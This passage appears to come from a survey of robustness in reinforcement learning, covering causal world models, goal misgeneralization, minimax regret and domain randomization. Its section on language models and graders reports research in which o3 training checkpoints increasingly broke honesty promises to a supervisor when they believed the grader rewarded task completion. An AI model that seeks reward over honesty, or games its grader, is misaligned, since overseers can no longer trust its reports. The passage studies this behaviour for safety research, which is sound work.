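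Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model can find decisions whose regret is proportional to the model's errors. Coping with all these shifts therefore takes the same information as knowing the causal model. So if the training data fit a world where shine causes slipperiness and one where it doesn't equally well, no algorithm can use those data to produce an agent with guaranteed low regret in both. The algorithm needs further assumptions, or data from the new conditions.

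The premise that decisions don't affect the world rules out most of reinforcement learning, including the block-pushing robot. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous car, which changes the traffic by driving in it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that robust agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect the environment, and showed how to apply the result to partially observable tasks.

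### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

Robustness to new goals is different from robustness to new conditions. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without an internal one. People who hold the opposite view often cite Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem is much weaker than that, since even a policy that always takes the same action could count as a "model" under it, and they set out to prove a stronger claim.

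The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, the agent sees the state in full, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ for goals up to depth n if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

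To extract a transition probability, an observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose the agent is a robot, and the observer wants to know how often a certain push puts a block on a mark. The robot must first raise or lower its arm, then make the push ten times. If it raises its arm, it meets the goal by hitting the mark at most r times. If it lowers its arm, it must hit the mark more than r times. The robot can't control how many pushes succeed, so its first movement shows which result it treats as more likely.

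If the true success rate is 30 percent, the probability of at most r hits is 38 percent when r is 2 and 65 percent when r is 3. A perfect robot therefore lowers its arm when r is 2 and raises it when r is 3. The observer can conclude from this switch that the success rate is between about 26 and 36 percent. With 100 pushes and a switch at 30, the range shrinks to between about 29.6 and 30.6 percent. Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields a complete transition model.

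A less reliable agent can switch too early or too late. For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the extracted model is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P is 30% | Largest error if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 6.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 101 | 0.9 | 20.5 points | 4.4 points |
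| 1,001 | 0.9 | 6.5 points | 1.4 points |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. But the model can still miss rare events. In the first row, the error bound for an event with a probability of 1 percent is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's behaviour might be consistent with the event never happening. Such errors can lead to bad choices, as in the earlier example where a small error in the 1 percent chance of falling off the table made the robot prefer the edge.

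Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, which have 2,000 transition probabilities. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. The condition may be stricter than necessary, though the test environments were very small.

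The theorem originally covered only deterministic agents. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act randomly, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The pushing example shows why this limit is needed. One of the two alternatives always comes true, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose its first movement succeeds half the time, whatever the real probabilities are. That is always at least half of the best possible success rate, so a robot that is allowed a failure rate of one half doesn't need a model of those probabilities. Cifuentes also extended the result to partially observable environments and showed that a much smaller family of goals is enough.

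### What the theorems leave open

The theorem about goals assumes that transition probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover the plastic table. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a state includes both the shine and the friction of the table, which always change together. A robot can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is to come next. It needs to know whether shine affects friction only if conditions change, as they do with the lamp.

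Neither theorem applies to narrow agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its behaviour need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, not how likely that result is. Similarly, a robot that only has to cope with changes in friction doesn't need a model of lamps. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorems don't establish which part.

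An agent can also learn the missing causal knowledge after it encounters a new environment. A robot that tests each new table with a gentle push may do well on all of them without knowing in advance how plastic differs from wood. Richens and Everitt's result still applies to such a robot, but the robot can get some of the causal information from the new table.

Even where a theorem applies, it shows only that someone could work out a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't mean the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain the same information. But an agent with such a table would have no predictions to compare with what happens, so it couldn't use the surprise-based monitors from the previous section. The theorems also don't show which goal an agent pursues when nobody specifies one, which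 the next section discusses.

Observers also rarely get to test an agent under every shift. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do in new environments, given its behaviour in old ones and assuming that a world model guides it. Behavioural data alone cannot narrow these bounds. For instance, if a robot has always pushed gently on shiny plastic tables, we can't tell whether it will push gently under a lamp that changes how shiny a table looks. That depends on whether its model links friction to shine or to plastic, and its past behaviour fits both.

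### Good directions without a good map

Some networks make excellent predictions but seem to lack a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Some models were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips.

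However, making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. They therefore used a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a map should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

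They also forced detours by replacing some of the models' chosen turns with random legal ones. The table gives the percentage of trips that still reached the destination by legal turns.

| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-route model | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random-walk model | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The kind of route in the training data seems to matter more than the amount. The random-walk model outperformed the shortest-route model, but it was also larger and had about 40 times as much training data. A third, equally large model, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of slightly varied shortest routes, did no better than the shortest-route model.

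When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations. They concluded that even this model was far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and concluded that it had a good map and used it. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited this activity to represent a different intersection near the destination, and in 93 percent of 200 test cases the model then chose the turn that was correct from there.

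The model's mistakes came from losing track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When a trip has already been long and the destination is still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but illegal at the current one. Situations at least 60 turns into a trip, with at least 20 turns left, made up 0.1 percent of those in training but 5.4 percent of those in one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct pattern, success in a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent.

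In the shortest-route model, by contrast, they could reliably read the position of only 13 percent of intersections, so that model does lack most of the map.

These results don't conflict with the theorems. A network without an accurate map would be a counterexample only if it still handled a wide range of goals and detours, but the shortest-route model failed as soon as 1 percent of its turns changed. The random-walk model shows that an accurate map isn't enough for robust behaviour, because an agent also has to find its place on the map in unfamiliar situations. Richens and Everitt's converse doesn't cover this, since it concerns the decisions that someone could derive from a model, and a trained network may derive them badly.

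### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then briefly trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should learn this quickly and generalise correctly. Instead, the predicted forces followed a nonsensical law that changed depending on the solar systems used.

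Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it represented the bins' positions only roughly, and it could not compute gravity without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up.

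What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve. With only the last two positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Both approaches predict an undisturbed orbit well. But if a passing object knocks the planet off course, the old ellipse is immediately wrong, while a model that computes the force from the current position and speed can continue from the new course. The network with the long history could predict undisturbed orbits without learning the forces, just as the robot can do its job in undisturbed workshops without learning whether shine matters.

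### An agent smaller than its world

If broad robustness requires an accurate model, an agent's size may limit how robust it can be. Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) is that in many problems the agent is far smaller than its environment. It can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state. Even a 100-by-100-pixel camera image in which each pixel is black or white has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no robot could store a separate prediction for each. Javed and Sutton don't expect faster computers to change this, because sensors will also deliver more data and other agents will make the world more complicated.

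A small agent can still know a lot about the parts of the world that are regular. The short formula v²/(2μg) gives the distance a block slides at every speed and every level of friction. The theorems also don't require a model of everything, so the robot can ignore the weather if it doesn't affect the block. But no short formula covers all the scratches, spills, worn motors and people leaning on the table. The robot has to approximate their effects, so no robot can achieve low regret under every possible shift.

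Richens and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that where an agent can't feasibly learn an accurate model, nobody can guarantee that it will succeed at long sequences of subgoals, and it will have to learn partly while acting. Designers can more reasonably ask for low regret over a stated range of shifts, for goals up to a stated length. They can also let the agent keep learning, which Javed and Sutton favour because an agent too small to represent the whole world can still track the part it is in. If the robot can estimate the friction of the table in front of it and correct that estimate after each push, it doesn't need to store the friction of every table it might meet.

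## Why might an agent stay capable but pursue the wrong goal?

A robot that corrects its friction estimate after each push can learn to put the block wherever it aims, but it may still aim at the wrong place. Suppose the painted mark was at the centre of every table in training, but is near the left edge of the table in a new workshop. If the robot pushes the block to the centre and stops, it earns no reward, even though it predicted the block's movement correctly.

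Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. If the robot had aimed at the mark but sent the block off the table, it would have lost its ability instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue that a wrong goal can be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because an incompetent agent causes accidents while a capable one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

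Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the reward function is exactly right. The agent scores badly in the new situation on the same reward it learned from, whereas a reward-hacking agent, as described earlier, scores well on a badly written reward.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states and actions it goes through. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R. The probability of the trajectory is then

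p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R),

where the sum runs over all candidate reward functions, η(R) is the prior probability of each, and p(τ|R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The other explanation is that the agent is a "device", which follows some fixed rule d without optimizing anything:

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d).

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average over its trajectories there.

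They calculated both quantities in a small grid world, where the candidate goals were the accessible squares. One policy kept walking to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was only 7 percent for another policy, which had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

For larger problems, the sums are intractable and nobody knows a good prior over goals, so in their main experiments Langosco and colleagues inferred the goals from the agents' behavior.

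### The coin, the cheese and the keys

The best-known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a game from the Procgen benchmark. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened in all ten training runs.

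Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. Even when trained without any moved coins, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so coins seem to have slightly influenced its behaviour.

The agent learned with PPO, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. The value estimate was high near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin barely changed it. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to go right, while the value estimate had learned to assign high value to being near the wall.

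Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Unless the region was quite large, these agents still relied on going to the corner, even though that no longer always worked in training.

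In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

The last game rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or give more frequent feedback,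 and keys come up more often than opened chests.

### When the reward fits several goals

If the mark is at the centre of every training table, pushing the block to the mark always earns the same reward as pushing it to the centre, so more practice on such tables can't favour one goal over the other. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.

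Goal misgeneralization is possible when training is ambiguous, meaning that an agent with the wrong goal can also be optimal in training. Any method that might produce any of the agents that are optimal in training might therefore produce one with the wrong goal.

Real training methods tend to produce some goals more often than others, even when those goals fit the training data equally well. All ten CoinRun agents learned to go right instead of going for the coin. A designer can therefore try to remove the ambiguity with different training data, or look for a learning method that tends to produce agents with the intended goal.

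A world model doesn't solve the problem if the agent has to learn what earns reward. A reward predictor that predicts reward at the centre of the table fits the training data just as well as one that predicts it at the mark. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by programming the reward into the planner, but only if the program can recognize the mark on a new table.

### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

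Training data often contain a few situations where the true and substitute goals differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why these may not be enough. In the paper, a level is *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal there can fall short of the best true return by more than some constant C.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If the mark is off-centre on 1 percent of the training tables, a robot that always aims for the centre gets an average return within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within that margin may produce such a robot, which would fail in a workshop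 where every mark is off-centre.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimise that regret. If the robot always aims for the centre, the adversary gives it tables with marks near the edge until it learns to aim for the mark.

They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible score on this objective also has a return within ε of the best under any mixture of the available levels. The agent is assumed to see everything about the level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, with a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. (If the agent sees only part of the level, zero regret may be impossible and the guarantee is weaker.)

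The proof requires that the adversary can find the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. It also assumes an ideal adversary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested real ones in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, in the second it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, and also tried none.

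With ordinary training on a fixed random mixture of levels (domain randomization), agents learned the right goal in the corner and chest games only once about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough. All the adversarial methods succeeded with 1 percent in the corner game. The best of them, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and makes small random edits to them. When it could calculate regret exactly, it still performed well in all three games with only one distinguishing level in every 100,000 training levels.

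The experimenters calculated regret exactly by solving every maze with a graph algorithm, which is impossible for most real tasks. The practical substitute is the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current average there. Suppose the best possible return is 0.8, the agent's best so far is 0.35, and its average is 0.3. Its regret is 0.5, but the estimate is only 0.05, so the adversary ignores the level. This appears to have happened in the chest game, where agents rarely did well by chance on distinguishing levels. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training.

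The adversarial methods also failed when training contained no levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, unless the edits could create such levels. If the adversary can move the block and change the friction but can't move the mark, the robot will keep aiming for the centre.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

If several goals fit an agent's training, a designer would like to know which one the agent will adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Many then learned to find a second object. After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, some with a new colour or new shapes.

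Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, whereas colour mattered more for the agent with the yellow gem, so it would be risky to assume that agents always generalize by one or the other. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If both goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

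The *latent policy gradients* model explains these effects with one number for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features. Training on a goal raises the numbers for that goal's features until the goal's value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all numbers start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
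| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on red diamonds | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A red diamond is already worth 2 when the second stage begins because it is red, so the diamond shape gains only 1. The model therefore predicts that the agent will prefer a green cross to a green diamond, even though the agent most recently learned to find diamonds. It should reach the cross first in about 73 percent of the episodes in which it reaches either one.

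The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, even when they fitted it only to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effects of order. All the agents had the same type of network and learned in simple mazes, with one training run per training history.

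### Language models and their graders

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on tasks that an automatic *grader* scores. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if all the verdicts in training are right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say. This differs from judging correctness only when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that is fully optimal for the training reward will imitate them.

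In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for whether a language model follows its grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They used training rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe the prompt or might recognize the test.

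They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either break a promise to be honest with its supervisor or leave the task unfinished.

| Percentage of promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | 40 | 87 |
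| Documents: the grader rewards honesty | 24 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. In another experiment, on 14 coding tests, the documents described preferences about style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, but the effect stayed roughly flat when the documents set two other parties against each other. This makes it less likely that the gap grew simply because later versions absorb documents better. The trend was stronger on some tests than others, though, and the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

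In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently looked for the effect in another model, Olmo 3, but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as whether code passes its tests. The two results are compatible because the models and their training differ, but vigji's result is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

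Where reward-seeking does occur, the remedy that worked for CoinRun may not work. Moving the coin makes an agent that runs to the right lose reward, but a model that correctly predicts its grader gets high reward in every graded task. If the grader is wrong, reward-seeking earns more than the intended behaviour. Minimax regret has the same problem because it needs a correct reward in the situations where reward-seeking and the intended goal differ.

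More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training tasks are diverse enough. A plausible reason is that a habit such as running to the right helps in only one kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait.

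### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic could object that the CoinRun agent is a network that turns images into button presses, and that "its goal is to go right" only redescribes what it does. Any behaviour is also optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did.

The usual reply is that a goal summarises behaviour, and that a good summary predicts behaviour nobody has observed yet. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, which replaced 276 separate comparisons with 24 scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required the agents to be so consistent. A function that rewards an agent for exactly what it did would fit the old comparisons perfectly but predict nothing about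 new ones. In the definition by Langosco and colleagues, the prior can give such contrived goals little weight.

A description of an agent's goal can also turn out to be wrong. Both "go to the wall" and "go right" fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour until the experimenters made the wall permeable, after which only "go right" did. But the agent's value estimate still favoured the wall, so a single goal doesn't describe the whole agent well. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, since the same model may consider its grader in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

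## How much does more varied training help?

A robot that has practiced on only one table can succeed without learning about friction. *Domain randomization* makes friction matter by training the robot in a simulator that changes it before every episode, along with the block's mass, the look of the table, the lighting and the motor delay. No simulated table matches a real one exactly, but if the simulated tables differ enough from one another, the real one may be like one more variant to the robot.

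Wide randomization can make a policy too cautious for the table it is on. Suppose the coefficient of friction varies between 0.1 and 0.4, the robot can't see it, and the block must never fall off an edge 30 centimetres away. A policy without memory has to use the same release speed on every table that looks alike. To be safe on the most slippery table, that speed can be at most 0.77 metres per second, which moves the block only 7.5 centimetres on the old wooden table, well short of the mark at 13. If the designers extend the range down to a friction of 0.02, the safe speed moves the block only 1.5 centimetres on the wooden table.

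A policy with memory can avoid most of this. It can begin with a gentle push at 0.3 metres per second, which moves the block 1.1 centimetres on wood and 4.6 on the most slippery table. A second push, at 0.96 metres per second on wood or 0.41 on the slippery table, can then cover the remaining distance. A recurrent network can learn to identify the current variant as it acts, without being programmed with these rules, because a policy that responds to the result of its first push earns more reward in training than one that ignores it. In the terms of the earlier section on epistemic POMDPs, the variant is the hidden part of the state.

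### From 100 levels to 100,000

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how many variants an agent needs. They introduced Procgen, the set of 16 games that CoinRun and the mazes in earlier sections come from. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on levels from the full range.

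With small training sets, the agents in almost every game did much better on the levels they had practiced than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose as the training set grew beyond a certain size. This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where more examples usually make the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think a large training set contains enough easy levels to teach the agent skills that it then uses on harder ones.

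They also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, much as older Atari benchmarks do. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Larger networks generalized better, though the gain varied by game.

The number of levels needed depends on how much the levels vary. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), 1,000 training levels are enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen requires more than 10,000. More levels usually also mean more training.

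In all these tests, the same program generated the training and test levels, so the results show how an agent copes with new examples of a familiar kind. Generating training levels that match levels from another source is a separate problem. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) lists it as an open challenge when generated levels are meant to prepare an agent for levels designed by people. Extra levels also don't help with a property that is the same in all of them, such as the position of the coin in the CoinRun experiment described earlier.

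### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

A real robot is a harder test because no simulator generated it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube with a five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube.

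The team's method, *automatic domain randomization*, sets the ranges automatically. It starts with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. It then repeatedly picks one property, such as friction, fixes it at the edge of its current range, and measures how well the policy does. It widens the range if the average result is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

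The team tested each policy on the real hand ten times with the same scramble, which took 43 moves.

| Training | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, several months, widest | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
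| The same policy, using cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, and cameras tracked only its position and orientation. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 percent. Small error rates also add up over long tasks, so a hand that completed 96.3 percent of its moves would finish all 43 only 20 percent of the time.

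The months-long runs used more computation as well as wider ranges, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. An easier task, in which the hand had to turn a plain block to up to 50 orientations in a row, gives a fairer comparison. Two policies were trained for the same time with the same computing power, one with hand-chosen ranges and one with automatic ranges. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes against 40.5, but much worse on the real hand, averaging 2.7 against 13.3.

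Randomization mattered at least as much for the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. When the network was trained without it, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

### Learning the variant while acting

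Akkaya and colleagues then tested whether the policy identified its surroundings, using 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the experimenters erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flips were slow again and then sped up. When they changed the physics instead, the policy also failed more often at first, probably because its next actions suited the old conditions. It partly adapted even to a disabled finger joint.

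The network's parameters stayed the same throughout these trials, so the adaptation came from its memory. The team also trained small classifiers to predict properties of the cube from that memory. At the start of a trial, the classifiers did little better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. After the policy had handled the cube for several seconds, they were right more than 80 percent of the time. They reached only 50 to 60 percent for the cube's mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass mattered less because the hand turned the cube slowly, which would mean that the policy mainly stored what its task required.

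### What the designers still have to choose

Manually chosen ranges can go out of date. An earlier OpenAI policy for turning the block averaged 18.8 successes on the real robot hand. When the team retested the same policy after changes to the hand and the simulator, it averaged 4.0.

Automatic randomization finds the ranges, but people still decide which properties to vary. The OpenAI team added disturbances generated by random networks during training to cover effects nobody had thought of. They then tested the policy on the real hand by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some of its fingers together and poking the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained for any of these conditions but still managed several moves in each. That is encouraging, though the team didn't measure how much its performance dropped.

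Variety also slows learning. When Akkaya and colleagues kept the ranges fixed, policies with wider ranges took longer to train, and they suspect that with wide enough ranges a policy would never begin to learn. Widening the ranges gradually avoids this, but the cube policy still needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Even when training varies every relevant property, a robot can fail on combinations it has rarely or never practiced. Suppose a shove goes wrong only when three independent properties, such as the block's mass, the motor delay and the slipperiness of the table, are all in the top tenth of their ranges. This happens on one random table in a thousand, so a robot that trains on 10,000 tables practices on about ten of them. If the failure requires six such properties, it happens on only one table in a million, and there is a 99 percent chance that the robot never trains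 on one. A designer can search for difficult combinations instead of relying on chance, as the minimax regret training in the previous section does.

### Copying the place where the robot will work

Another approach is to simulate the place where the robot will work and train it on random variations of that simulation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real robot, its surroundings and the objects it handles in simulation, then varies their appearance and arrangement, the clutter, the physics and the camera position. World Labs reports that policies trained only in these simulations worked on several kinds of real robot, in some cases for hours, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on real robots.

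This is a company's account of its own product on tasks that the company had first reconstructed. It is evidence that designers can make a known workplace familiar to a robot before it arrives, but it doesn't show how the same robot would do in a workshop that nobody had scanned. Walking robots may depend less on such detailed copies, since they mostly need to deal with the ground and their own bodies. World Labs cites four-legged robots as an area where simulation is already well established.

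The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that reinforcement learning in conventional physics simulators, with simulations built from real scenes, will become the standard way to make robots reliable. These simulators differ from the learned video models that an earlier section found inaccurate about failed grasps. Robot developers currently rely mostly on imitation, with people correcting the robot's mistakes as in DAgger, and Vedder considers this impractical for every new task. Broad pretraining already helps. According to Vedder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which learned partly from first-person videos of people and recordings of remote-controlled robots, can do basic robot tasks without any training on them. Vedder still describes reliability as the main weakness of today's robot models.

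### A superhuman player with a simple weakness

Unlike a robot's physical surroundings, an opponent in a game tries to make the agent fail. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. It is also given the exact rules, so the model of the game it uses to plan ahead contains no errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found a way to beat it in more than 97 percent of games, at settings where it is far stronger than any human.

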